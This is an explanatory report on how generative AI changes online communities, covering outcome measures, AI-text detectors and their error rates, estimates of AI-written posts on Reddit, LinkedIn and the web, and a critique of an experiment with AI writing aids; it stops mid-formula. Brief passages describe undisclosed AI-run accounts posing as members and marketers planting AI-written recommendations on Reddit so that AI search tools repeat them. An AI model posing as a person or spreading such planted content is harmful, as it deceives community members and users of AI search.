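# How Generative AI Changes the Quality, Authenticity and Tone of Online Communities

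## What is being measured when people say AI has made a community better or worse?

Online communities are groups of people, many of whom have never met, who talk to each other on the internet over months or years. They include discussion forums, question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, patient support groups, and Reddit's topic groups, known as subreddits. For most of their history, people wrote nearly everything in them. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt. Members now draft posts with LLMs, site owners put AI summaries above long discussions, and AI runs some accounts that appear to belong to people. There is more than one answer to whether this has made communities better or worse, because a community can become busier and politer while its members come to think less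 of it.

### What members get and who supplies it

In *Evidence-based social design*, Resnick and Kraut use "online community" for any online place where people meet to talk, exchange information, learn, play or keep each other company. In their account, all these places involve ongoing interaction among people.

*Community Effort in Online Groups* (Butler, Sproull and colleagues, 2007) lists several benefits of belonging to an online community: information, whether an answer to one's own question or something learned by reading along; company and support; visibility, since being seen as skilled may help a person at work; and the satisfaction of helping.

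Volunteers supply most of this. They answer questions, and some of them moderate, which means enforcing the rules, removing bad posts and settling quarrels. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022) estimates that Reddit's unpaid moderators spent 466 hours a day on moderation actions in 2020, worth about $3.4 million a year at the median rate of American freelancers. Butler and colleagues count reading as work too, because few people keep writing after their readers leave. Resnick and Kraut observe that a small minority typically contributes most of the content. In Freenet, an open-source software project, only 30 of the 369 people on the discussion lists ever wrote any code. A community can therefore lose the few people who write most of its answers while its membership barely changes.

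### How AI comes in

The usual label, "AI-generated content", is too broad. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) apply it both to text that an AI wrote alone and to text that a person and an AI made together, and they note that no agreed term exists for the whole range. Separating these kinds of text is useful when judging AI's effects on a community.

An AI-assisted post is one that a person publishes after using AI to draft, suggest or revise some of it. Researchers call the wider practice AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) describes it as communication in which AI systems take part in producing or transforming the messages people send each other. An AI-generated post is one whose text AI wrote entirely, whoever published it. Readers may not be able to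 tell the two apart, but an assisted post normally comes from someone who holds the opinion and can answer a follow-up question.

Platform AI is AI that the site itself runs in the discussion, such as a thread summary or a bot that comments. Members can usually see that it is there. An undisclosed AI account is one that someone sets up to look like a member's while an LLM writes its posts, so members cannot see that AI is involved. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of health communities on Reddit, also distinguishes AI text that platform features add openly from AI text that people post without disclosing it.

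AI can also change a community even when none of the posts are AI-generated. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a programming error may never ask the forum, so nobody there answers the question and later visitors don't find an answer. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) describes a halfway case in health communities, where members consult an AI privately, then bring its output back to the group to discuss, along with their own worries and tentative judgments about it.

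### The outcomes

Participation covers the number and length of members' posts and how evenly they share the posting. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) measures evenness with normalised Shannon entropy. If *n* people take part and person *i* writes a share *p*ᵢ of the comments, evenness is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ divided by ln *n*. It equals 1 when everyone writes the same amount and 0 when one person writes everything.

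Engagement is how others respond to a post, through replies, votes and reactions, whether or not they approve of it. The site that Møller and colleagues built offered the reactions "Like", "Love", "Funny" and "Dislike", so a total of all four would go up if people disliked more of what they read.

Perceived quality is how informative and good readers judge a comment or discussion to be. Møller and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed that the comments were "informative and high-quality". Because these ratings are opinions, a fluent but wrong answer may be rated highly.

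Perceived authenticity is how far readers believe that a post expresses a real person's own thought and effort. The definition includes effort because people judge work partly by the effort they believe went into it, according to earlier research described in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026). A post that its author worked hard on therefore scores low if readers think a machine wrote it.

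Trust is how far readers are willing to rely on a post, the person behind it or the community as a whole. Surveys can ask about it fairly directly. For example, the questionnaire in *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences* (2025) asks Reddit users to rate whether members of a subreddit they visit "can be counted on to help others".

Tone, meaning how people speak to each other, is harder to pin down, and much of the research relies on Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives any comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A score of 0.8 does not mean that eight raters in ten would call the comment toxic, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues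 (2026) in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They argue that the score matches neither agreement among raters nor severity, and that Jigsaw normalised it against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, which no real forum resembles. The classifier also rates each text without its context and, they report, only its first 501 characters, so an AI-assisted comment that opens with two courteous paragraphs and ends in a sneer could be scored as non-toxic. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, so scores from different years may not be comparable. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until 31 December 2026, after which nobody can rerun the old measurements. Most of these problems affect comparisons between groups of comments scored at the same time less than they affect claims about how toxic a community is in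 absolute terms.

Hartmann and colleagues also dispute the idea that toxicity drives people away. A hostile comment can repel some readers and draw others into the argument, so engagement may well rise as tone worsens.

The remaining outcomes concern division. Ideological polarisation is the distance between the political positions that two sides express. Affective polarisation is hostility and distrust between the sides, whatever the distance between their positions. According to Mahir, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Political polarization and mental wellbeing*, researchers usually measure ideological polarisation with ideology scales or questions about particular policies. For affective polarisation, they say, researchers usually use "feeling thermometers", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group, or ask whether people would be willing to mix with the other side. Scholars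 disagree about how closely the two are connected. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) describes the dispute in the United States, where some scholars hold that policy differences contribute to the animosity and others that it comes mainly from parties having aligned with religion, race, class and place.

The word "express" in the first of these definitions matters when AI helps with the wording. If a tool softens comments before people post them, a researcher working from the text will find the two sides closer together even though nobody has changed their mind.

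Opinion segregation is the degree to which people talk mainly with others who share their view. Huq and colleagues measure it by assortativity. In the simplest version, with two camps, let *w* be the share of conversational ties that join people from the same camp and *c* the share expected if ties formed at random. Assortativity is then (*w* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), which is 1 when people talk only within their camp, about 0 when camp makes no difference, and negative when most ties cross the divide. Segregation is only the second of three conditions that *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) sets for an echo chamber: the members think alike, they listen mainly to each other, and this strengthens their views.

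### An invented thread

Suppose someone on a town forum asks whether the council should close Mill Street to cars. Six members follow the thread, three in favor and three against. One writes five comments, another writes two, a third writes one, and the rest only read. One commenter calls another an idiot. Now suppose the same thread had a button that drafts replies for members who want them. All six members write two comments each. The comments are longer and more polite, but they repeat the same points in similar phrases. The following week, the three opponents start their own thread because they are bored rather than angry.

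| Outcome | Invented measure | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | comments (evenness) | 8 (0.50) | 12 (1.00) |
| Engagement | reactions (of which dislikes) | 6 (1) | 14 (6) |
| Perceived quality | rating, 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Perceived authenticity | rating, 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Trust | would rely on advice given here, 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Tone | average toxicity score | 0.25 | 0.08 |
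| Ideological polarisation | gap between the camps on a seven-point scale | 4 | 4 |
| Affective polarisation | warmth towards the other camp, 0 to 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Opinion segregation | assortativity one week later | −0.2 | 1.0 |

A researcher who counted comments and scored toxicity would report a success, while one who used a questionnaire would report a decline, and both would be right. The last row also affects how to read the row on tone. Once the opponents have left, the original thread will probably be even friendlier, and Huq and colleagues warn that talk can look more positive because people have already sorted themselves into like-minded groups.

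Whether the town forum is better off depends on whom you ask. Resnick and Kraut point out that achieving most goals improves a community for some people and worsens it for others. The moderators may be delighted that quiet members spoke up, but a member who came to hear what her neighbours think has less reason to come back. Subreddits also differ in what they reward, so *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) tries to infer their values from the comments that members vote up.

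### Three kinds of evidence

To find out whether AI caused any of these changes, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it. The most direct way is a randomised experiment, in which researchers build a small forum, recruit participants and randomly assign who gets AI. Because the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the AI. Møller and colleagues placed 680 Americans in groups of five and gave each group one of four AI tools or none. They assigned tools to whole groups because members read and answer each other, so a tool given to only some members would also affect the rest and blur the comparison. Researchers can also question every participant straight afterwards, which makes these experiments well suited to measuring perceived quality and authenticity.

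Their weakness is a lack of realism. The participants know they are in a study. In that study they discussed each topic for ten minutes, and ten minutes among strangers cannot show whether regulars gradually leave over a year. *Outer Limits* (2026) adds that participants' reputations are not at stake in simulated settings, because their real contacts do not see what they do. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compared the main ways of experimenting on social media and found that, across all of them, designs closer to life on a real platform tend to give up more control and isolation. Some researchers run randomised experiments on live platforms, for instance by posting from accounts they control. They get genuine reactions but have little control over who sees the posts, and the people reacting often do not know they are in an experiment.

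Natural experiments start from an event that the researchers did not arrange, such as the release of a chatbot or a change in a site's rules, that touched some communities and left others alone. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in the other. Say a site switches on AI summaries in some of its communities. Those communities go from 100 questions a week to 105. The others, over the same weeks, go from 100 to 93. The estimated effect is

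(105 − 100) − (93 − 100) = 5 − (−7) = 12 questions a week.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 5, because it doesn't account for whatever was pulling questions down everywhere. The communities don't need to start at the same level. If the others had gone from 150 to 143, the answer would still be 12.

All of this assumes what *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) calls parallel trends, meaning that without the summaries, the affected communities would also have slipped by 7, from 100 to 93. Researchers cannot observe that outcome, so they cannot test the assumption directly, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains. They usually check whether the two groups moved together before the event. This is somewhat reassuring, but Roth and colleagues caution that these checks often lack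 the statistical power to detect a divergence, so finding none does not establish that the trends were parallel.

The method also requires that members did not react before the event, for example by holding back questions because they had heard that a new feature was coming, and that the event did not affect the comparison group. Suppose 4 of the weekly questions in the affected communities came from people who would otherwise have asked them in the comparison group. Without the summaries, the comparison group would have fallen only to 97 and, assuming parallel trends, so would the affected communities. The true effect is 105 − 97 = 8, but the method still returns 12 because it counts each question that moved both as a gain for one group and as a loss for the other. The release of ChatGPT raises a related problem because it reached nearly everyone at once. Researchers have to look for communities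 that it affected less, perhaps because chatbots handle their subject badly, and estimate the difference between the more and less exposed communities. If both lost members to ChatGPT, the total loss is larger than the estimate.

Natural experiments can follow real members for months or years, but mostly through data the site has stored, such as posts, votes and dates. Unless someone was surveying readers at the time, there is no record of whether they found the posts authentic.

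The remaining kind of evidence is a count of AI-written posts, made with a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Detectors flag some human posts and miss some AI ones, but running one over several years of posts can give a rough picture of when AI text arrived and where it is concentrated. The count alone does not show whether the AI text displaced anything or whether anyone minded it. AI-assisted posts are also hard to count because they are neither clearly human nor clearly AI. And detectors cannot pick up some of AI's influence. When someone asks a chatbot instead of the community, there is no post to check, and when a member retells a chatbot's advice in their own words, the text is human-written.

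## How much of what people post is written by AI, and who posts it?

AI appears to write about one in fifty replies and one in nine thread-starting posts on Reddit, and about two in five of the longer posts on LinkedIn. Researchers and companies estimate these shares by running detectors on large collections of posts. Where AI text is rare, a detector can wrongly flag nearly as many posts as it correctly flags, so interpreting the figures requires some understanding of how detectors work.

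### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and usually picks a token that it rates as probable. Another LLM will tend to rate the resulting text as probable too, whereas people make odder choices. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector of this kind, runs a text through a small LLM and computes

score = Σ (log *p*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / √(Σ *v*ₜ),

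where *p*ₜ is the probability that the small model gives to the token at position *t*, *m*ₜ is the average log-probability over all the tokens it could have put there, and *v*ₜ is the variance. The score is high when the text keeps landing on the more probable options. Binoculars, a similar detector, uses two LLMs instead of one.

Other detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection, helped release one called Open Pangram, a small LLM trained to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. A classifier can pick up subtler patterns than predictability, but it may do badly on kinds of writing missing from its training data.

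Both kinds of detector work poorly on short comments, because each token carries little evidence and a short text has few tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three predictability detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, setting a cut-off for each length that would wrongly flag 5% of human passages. Binoculars did best, catching 59% of the AI passages at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, but only 10.5% at 10 tokens, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

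Detection gets worse if someone sets the cut-off on long texts and then applies it to short ones. Suppose a cut-off lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average human score, so that it flags 1% of human texts. In texts a quarter as long, the scores spread out twice as widely, so the same cut-off is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and flags 12.2%. Janga and Zhan found that a cut-off they set for Binoculars at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of human passages at 10 tokens. The simplest detector they tried flagged only 1%, because short human texts got lower scores on average, but it missed nearly all the AI text. So a moderator who runs an essay detector on one-line replies may not know whether it will flag too many human replies or miss too many AI ones.

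Reddit comments are hard to classify as AI or human even when they are not tiny. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had four LLMs write posts to match real titles and replies to match real posts. They used Fast-DetectGPT to score these texts alongside human writing from before ChatGPT, with no text shorter than 200 characters. For posts, the chance that a random AI text scored higher than a random human one was between 0.88 and 0.97; a useless detector would get 0.5. For comments, it was 0.79 when GPT-4o had written them and between 0.55 and 0.66 for the other three models.

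### From flags to a share

Suppose AI wrote 3% of the comments in a community, or 30 of every 1,000. A detector that catches 80% of AI comments and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 24 AI comments and about 19 human ones. That is about 4.3% of all comments. Only about 55% of the flagged comments would be AI-written, so a moderator who deleted them all would remove about four human comments for every five AI ones.

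Someone who only wants to know the overall share can undo the errors, provided they know how large the errors are. Let *p* be the true share of AI comments, *s* the share of AI comments that the detector catches, *f* the share of human comments that it wrongly flags, and *q* the share of all comments that it flags. Then *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and rearranging gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.0434 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.03.

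When AI text is rare, the estimate depends heavily on *f*, the share of human comments the detector wrongly flags. Suppose the detector flags 4.34% of all comments. If *f* is 4%, the true AI share is about 0.4%, but if *f* is 1%, the true share is 4.2%. An error in *s*, the share of AI comments the detector catches, matters less. If *s* is 60% instead of 80%, the estimate rises from 3% to 4%.

Researchers can't simply copy the false-positive rate, *f*, from a benchmark either. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the detector Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On webpages from 2019 to 2021, when almost nobody was publishing LLM text, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The researchers used these old pages to estimate a false-positive rate for each kind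 of page, and used labelled collections of AI text to estimate how much the detector misses.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared how the average detector score of each group of communities changed after ChatGPT's release, as in difference-in-differences, rather than labelling individual posts. If a detector always scores one group's writing too high by the same amount, that bias cancels out. The comparison shows whether AI text grew faster in one group than in another, but not how much AI text there is.

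### Reddit

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38.1 million comments posted in 51 large subreddits from January 2022 to December 2024. They chose the detector Fast-DetectGPT partly because trained classifiers mostly learn from news articles and essays and do worse on conversation. To be cautious, they looked only at the 9.0 million comments with at least 250 tokens, and counted a comment as AI-generated only when the detector gave a probability of at least 0.99.

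By that standard, little of the text was AI-written. The highest monthly share in any subreddit was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. r/malefashionadvice reached 7.69% and r/askscience 6.33%, both in July 2023, while r/politics never rose above 1.28%. Support groups on painful subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had very little. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go to political subreddits to give their own views and have little use for AI-written ones, which seems plausible, though they did not ask users.

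I would trust the r/teenagers figure least because the detector was already flagging comments there as AI-written before ChatGPT existed.

 

La Cava and colleagues found those early comments repetitive and unpunctuated, and attributed them to older, cruder text generators. Another explanation is that teenagers sometimes paste the same phrase many times, and a detector that looks for predictable text will flag this even when a person wrote it. The study does not subtract a false-positive rate for each subreddit, so the peak may include many comments written by people.

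The cautious settings also miss some AI text. Lowering the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles the estimate. Three in four comments were too short to examine, and AI-assisted comments that a member has reworked may score below the cut-off. But the short comments may contain less AI text than the long ones, since people have less reason to ask a chatbot for a one-line reply.

La Cava and colleagues also report that about 2% of active users had at least one comment flagged as AI-written. These users account for all the AI text by definition, because the study counts anyone with a flagged comment as an AI user. In most periods, roughly a fifth of their comments were flagged, which suggests a habit. However, a member with five long comments, one of them wrongly flagged, would also have a fifth flagged.

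Voters did not seem to penalize AI comments. La Cava and colleagues compared upvotes minus downvotes for AI and human comments within the same subreddit and month, wherever there were at least 50 of each. They found no consistent difference in 76 of 102 comparisons. AI comments did better in 25 of the other 26, ten of them in r/relationship_advice, where their warm style may help. For posts that open threads, few quarterly comparisons showed a clear difference, and AI posts did worse in eight of those and better in six. The researchers did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity, and the AI comments were longer, so we can't tell from the votes whether readers like AI writing itself.

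Ibrahim and Zaki cover the period up to late 2025. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. They found no such difference in comments. Because Fast-DetectGPT can barely detect most AI comments, they repeated the test with Binoculars, which detected comments by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 fairly well but did poorly on those by the other two models. Both detectors could have missed a rise in comments written by harder-to-detect models.

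The newest figures for Reddit come from companies that sell AI detectors and benefit when AI text looks widespread. One of them, Originality.ai, published *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025*. Another, Pangram, published data in July 2026 from volunteers who let its browser extension scan the posts they scrolled past. It classed 11.6% of Reddit's top-level posts as AI-generated but 98.1% of replies as human, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The gap between posts and replies remained after Pangram allowed for length. An earlier academic estimate, cited by La Cava and colleagues, was about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. These estimates cover different periods and use different detectors, so the difference between 2.5% and 15% does not measure growth.

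### Other platforms and the wider web

Pangram's volunteers saw about a million posts of at least 50 words on five platforms between April and June 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces the company's breakdown by post length.

| Platform | Fully AI-generated, 50 to 250 words | Fully AI-generated, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
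| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Long posts contain more AI text than short ones everywhere except on Substack, a newsletter platform. PPC Land reports that Pangram classed another 22.9% of long articles on X as a mix of human and AI writing.

False alarms probably explain little of this. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000 (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). Visokay and colleagues, who do not work for Pangram, ran a later version on 20,100 webpages from before 2022, and it flagged two, about the same rate. This supports Spero's figure, although the test used webpages rather than social media posts.

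The sample is a bigger worry because it consists of people who installed an AI detector. Spero argues that the figures are a lower bound, since these people are likely to block accounts that post AI text. But they may have installed the detector because their feeds were full of AI text, in which case the figures would be too high for everyone else.

The available estimates for Quora and Wikipedia are older. La Cava and colleagues cite two from 2024, one that roughly 40% of articles on Quora and Medium were AI-generated, and another that over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles contained AI text. Both are weak evidence of how much AI text those sites contain now.

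Across the web as a whole, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for detector error in the way described above. The share was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most and 27.5% on those with the fewest such links, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. The two groups of sites with the fewest such links account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since late 2021. Much of the web's AI text is therefore on pages that few people are likely to visit, whereas Pangram's data consists of posts that its volunteers had scrolled past.

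Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written depend heavily on method. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran Open Pangram on English pages and found significant signs of AI in 10% of those from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages. Pew did not correct for detector error, but that can't explain the whole gap. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it catches 72% of AI text, as Open Pangram did in one of the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, the correction formula raises Pew's 10% only to about 13%. The two teams probably also used different thresholds for counting a page as AI-written, since a page with light AI editing may not show "significant" signs.

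Pew's share rises to over a third when it counts only pages published since ChatGPT's release. The share of new articles that are mainly AI-generated may have levelled off. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite in which that share stayed near 50% for over a year. The total can still rise as new pages are added to old ones.

### Who posts AI text, and why

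The simplest reason to post AI material is that it is quick to make, so it need not be as good. The clearest evidence comes from *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users, where one channel offers creators a built-in AI tool. The study matched each of 2,497 creators who first used the tool in late March 2025 with a similar creator who did not use it. Over the next two months, the AI users typically uploaded four more videos than their counterparts, but the two groups' total views were about the same.

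On average, AI videos held viewers' attention less well than human-made ones. In 47,288 matched viewings, people were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI video past the platform's minimum, usually seven seconds. They were also 2.7 points less likely to finish it, even though AI videos were on average half as long. The creators made up for this lower appeal by posting more, so viewers were shown more of the videos they liked less.

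The platform's recommendation system gave AI videos less exposure. In its first month, a typical AI video appeared on viewers' screens 59 fewer times than a matched human video. When AI uploads rose, new AI videos tended to get less exposure over the following days. A forum that lists posts in order of arrival does not limit bulk posting in this way. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, which has an interest in showing that its kind of algorithm can manage AI uploads. The labels also mark only videos from the platform's own tool. An outside detector flagged 24% of a sample of unlabelled videos, so some of the "human" creators may have used AI too. If so, the real gap in appeal is probably wider than the measured one.

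Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for signs of AI and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 rise in the AI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments, which the author can see. AI-assisted posts were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to comment or follow, and these and other features accounted for 92% of the association. An author could get much the same result by writing such posts unaided, but AI makes that easier.

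The 20% of authors who relied most on AI posted an average of 5.3 times over nine months, compared with 3.9 times for the 20% who relied on it least. The heaviest users also wrote less about politics (1.6% of posts against 5.9%) and more about work. Changes over time don't clearly show whether AI makes people post more. Authors whose AI use rose posted 10.7% more often afterwards, but those whose use fell also posted 4.5% more often, and those whose use barely changed posted less. Authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India had higher AI scores than those in the United States or Britain. Detector error could explain some of this difference, since Janga and Zhan cite studies in which detectors wrongly flagged people writing in a second language.

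Pangram found more AI text on LinkedIn, where members post under their real names, than on largely anonymous Reddit. A LinkedIn post is often an advertisement for its author, who benefits from being seen regularly whether or not they wrote the post themselves. LinkedIn also made AI easy to use. According to 404 Media, it had AI writing tools in its posting box for years before it began discouraging AI content in May 2026.

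Marketers have a different reason to post on Reddit. AI search tools often draw on Reddit threads, so if a company plants a recommendation there, a chatbot may repeat it to people who never open the thread. 404 Media reports that companies are doing this, but doesn't estimate how many. Reddit's ordinary readers also make it attractive to marketers. In a survey by Siege Media, a marketing agency, 40% of American adults who had heard of Reddit said they at least somewhat trusted the Reddit results that search engines showed them.

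Such a post can succeed without upvotes, as long as a crawler finds it. It also costs little to try. PPC Land describes a network of more than 200 websites that used LLMs to produce clickbait for as little as $2.25 an article. Reddit deletes AI posts and bans accounts that spam, but a planted recommendation looks like an ordinary member's opinion, and a marketer needs only a few to stay up.

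## What happens to a discussion when members get AI help with their comments?

Møller and colleagues tested how AI help affects discussion in an experiment with 680 Americans, in which some groups had an AI tool and others had none. Members with AI help wrote longer comments, and readers often thought worse of the discussions. The paper also claims, on thinner evidence, that AI help raises participation, makes discussion feel less authentic, and worsens later comments by people who don't use it.

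### Four tools in a small forum

Møller and colleagues recruited participants in January 2025 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and aimed for a sample that matched the US population. They formed 136 groups of five, 27 of which had no AI. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics, in random order: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Every discussion opened with a post and a few comments copied from Reddit. Participants could reply to any comment or react to it with one of seven emojis. The researchers did not allow outside AI.

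All four tools ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, but they took over different amounts of the writing. Feedback did the least. It critiqued a member's draft on request, up to three times per comment, for example by pointing out that the argument was unclear or the tone wrong. Conversation Starter offered ideas for answering a particular comment, such as a question to ask or an experience to share, and the researchers instructed the model not to supply the exact words. Chat was a sidebar chatbot that members could message about anything, up to eight times per topic. Suggestions wrote the whole reply. When a member picked a comment, it produced three replies, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing, and the member could post any of them unchanged or edit it first.

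Participants in each AI group watched a demonstration of that group's tool. The site did not label comments written with AI help, but members could easily guess that the rest of their group had the tool too.

The table compares each tool's groups with the groups that had no AI, except in the first and last rows, which cover only people who had a tool.

| Outcome | Feedback | Conversation Starter | Chat | Suggestions |
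|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who used the tool at least once | 75% | 72% | 94% | 64% |
| Length of comments | longer | longer | longer | longer |
| Evenness of participation | no clear change | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Dislikes | more | more | more | more |
| Perceived quality of others' comments | no clear change | lower | lower | no clear change |
| Rating of replies received, difference on a five-point scale | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.18 | +0.07 |
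| Group members suspected of using AI (14% without AI) | 39% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Would use such a tool on social media, 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

### What the writers did

Almost everyone with Chat tried it, probably because people already knew how to use a chatbot. Most did not ask it to write for them. Of the 960 messages they sent, about 35% were casual talk about the topic, 24% were fact checks, and only 13% asked for help with writing a response. In the discussion of oats, fact checks made up 40% of messages. Between 13% and 16% of Chat users' comments shared wording with the chatbot's answers.

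People used Feedback differently depending on the topic. In the discussion of cats and dogs, they posted 42% of their drafts unchanged after reading the advice. They revised more often when discussing oats or basic income, and 17% of the revisions in the basic income discussion strengthened the argument.

Suggestions had the smallest share of users of the four tools, but those users relied on it often. The 83 people who tried it selected 1,197 suggested replies, about 14 each, or nearly five in every ten-minute discussion. Just under half of the selected replies agreed with the comment they answered, and 21% disagreed. Møller and colleagues conclude that people avoid disagreement on divisive topics, since the agreeing share was 51% for basic income and 43% for cats and dogs. I find this unconvincing because the disagreeing share was only slightly lower for basic income (20%) than for cats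 and dogs (23%). The difference between the topics was also not statistically significant, even though the test treated every selection as independent when many came from the same person. None of the four tools aimed to help people disagree well, but other researchers have built tools that try to.

Members wrote longer comments with every tool. Chat users averaged 28.6 words per comment, compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. Only Conversation Starter spread the comments more evenly across members.

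Comments written with Conversation Starter also seemed to draw more replies. In the groups that had the tool, a comment's odds of getting a reply were about 35% higher if its author had used it, after controlling for the topic, the time left and how busy the thread was. About a third of the ideas that members took up were questions, which invite answers. But members chose when to use the tool, and they may have used it on the comments that interested them most, which other people would also want to discuss. Because the analysis compares comments only within these groups, it does not show that they exchanged more replies than the groups without AI.

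### What the readers thought

Readers gave more dislikes with all four tools, including Feedback, whose users wrote their own drafts. Møller and colleagues report reactions by type of group, not by comment, so the figures don't show whether AI had helped with the disliked comments. Part of the rise may be due to the researchers' instructions to the model, which asked for direct, informal language in three of the four tools and, for Chat and Suggestions, said that replies did not have to be overly respectful. People in the Suggestions groups also gave more "Love" reactions, so the tool may have produced some replies that pleased people and others that annoyed them.

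Participants with Chat or Conversation Starter rated the comments they read as less informative and lower in quality than participants without AI did. Longer comments may be part of the reason. If group members write as many comments as before but make each one ten words longer, everyone has 50% more to read in the same ten minutes.

Each participant also rated up to ten replies to their own comments. In a simple comparison, these ratings were lower with every tool except Suggestions. After Møller and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, work and party, only the drop with Conversation Starter, 0.29 points, was statistically clear. This was the largest effect of any tool, but it was about the size of the gap between parties, as Republicans rated replies 0.25 points higher than Democrats did. It is odd that Conversation Starter did worst, since it was the only tool associated with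 more replies. It may have prompted people to ask and answer questions that nobody much cared about.

In groups with an AI tool, participants suspected 38% to 44% of their fellow members of using AI, depending on the tool, compared with 14% in groups without one. Suspicion was as high with Feedback as with Chat, even though Feedback only commented on people's own drafts. Some of the suspicion therefore probably came from knowing the tool was there rather than from the comments. It may still have been correct, since 94% of people with Chat used it at least once. Experiments that keep the text the same and change what readers believe about its author could test whether suspicion itself lowers ratings.

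### How well the evidence supports the claims

The detailed figures come from the June 2025 preprint by Møller and colleagues. The abstract of the 2026 version in *Scientific Reports* repeats the preprint's main claims, including that some tools increase "user engagement and volume of generated content".

That claim rests mostly on the length of comments. The preprint does not compare the number of comments between groups with and without AI, so groups with AI might have written fewer but longer ones. It does report that people with Chat, and to a lesser extent Suggestions, became more likely to agree that AI suggestions could make them participate in online discussions. But they gave this opinion about what they might do only minutes after a researcher had shown them a new tool. Everyone in the study had also agreed to join a discussion for money. On a real forum, most of the people a writing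 tool might encourage read but never post, and the experiment included none of them.

The evidence on authenticity is indirect because Møller and colleagues did not ask participants how far they thought a comment expressed a real person's own thought and effort. They infer a loss of authenticity from suspicion of AI use and from optional written remarks by 245 participants. In 34 of those remarks, people called the AI's responses too generic. Many of these remarks concern what the tool offered its user, not what other members posted. Suspicion of AI use is also not the same as low authenticity. Someone who asks Chat whether oats lower cholesterol and then writes their own comment has used AI, but the comment still expresses their own thought.

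The claim about spillover has the least support. Møller and colleagues write that AI help lowers the quality of later conversation in a thread, "even among users not using the AI themselves". To test this, they would have to compare the comments people wrote without the tool in groups that had it with comments from groups that had no AI. The analyses they describe compare whole groups, so a lower average rating in a Chat group could come entirely from the comments that Chat helped to write. The site logged when people used their tool, so the researchers could probably make this comparison with their existing data, though people who choose not to use a tool may differ from those who do. A better test would give the tool to one member of each group and measure what the other four write.

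The statistical tests also overstate how much information the study contains. Members of a group read the same comments, so their ratings are likely to resemble one another. One very funny member, or one very rude one, can shift the ratings of the other four. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

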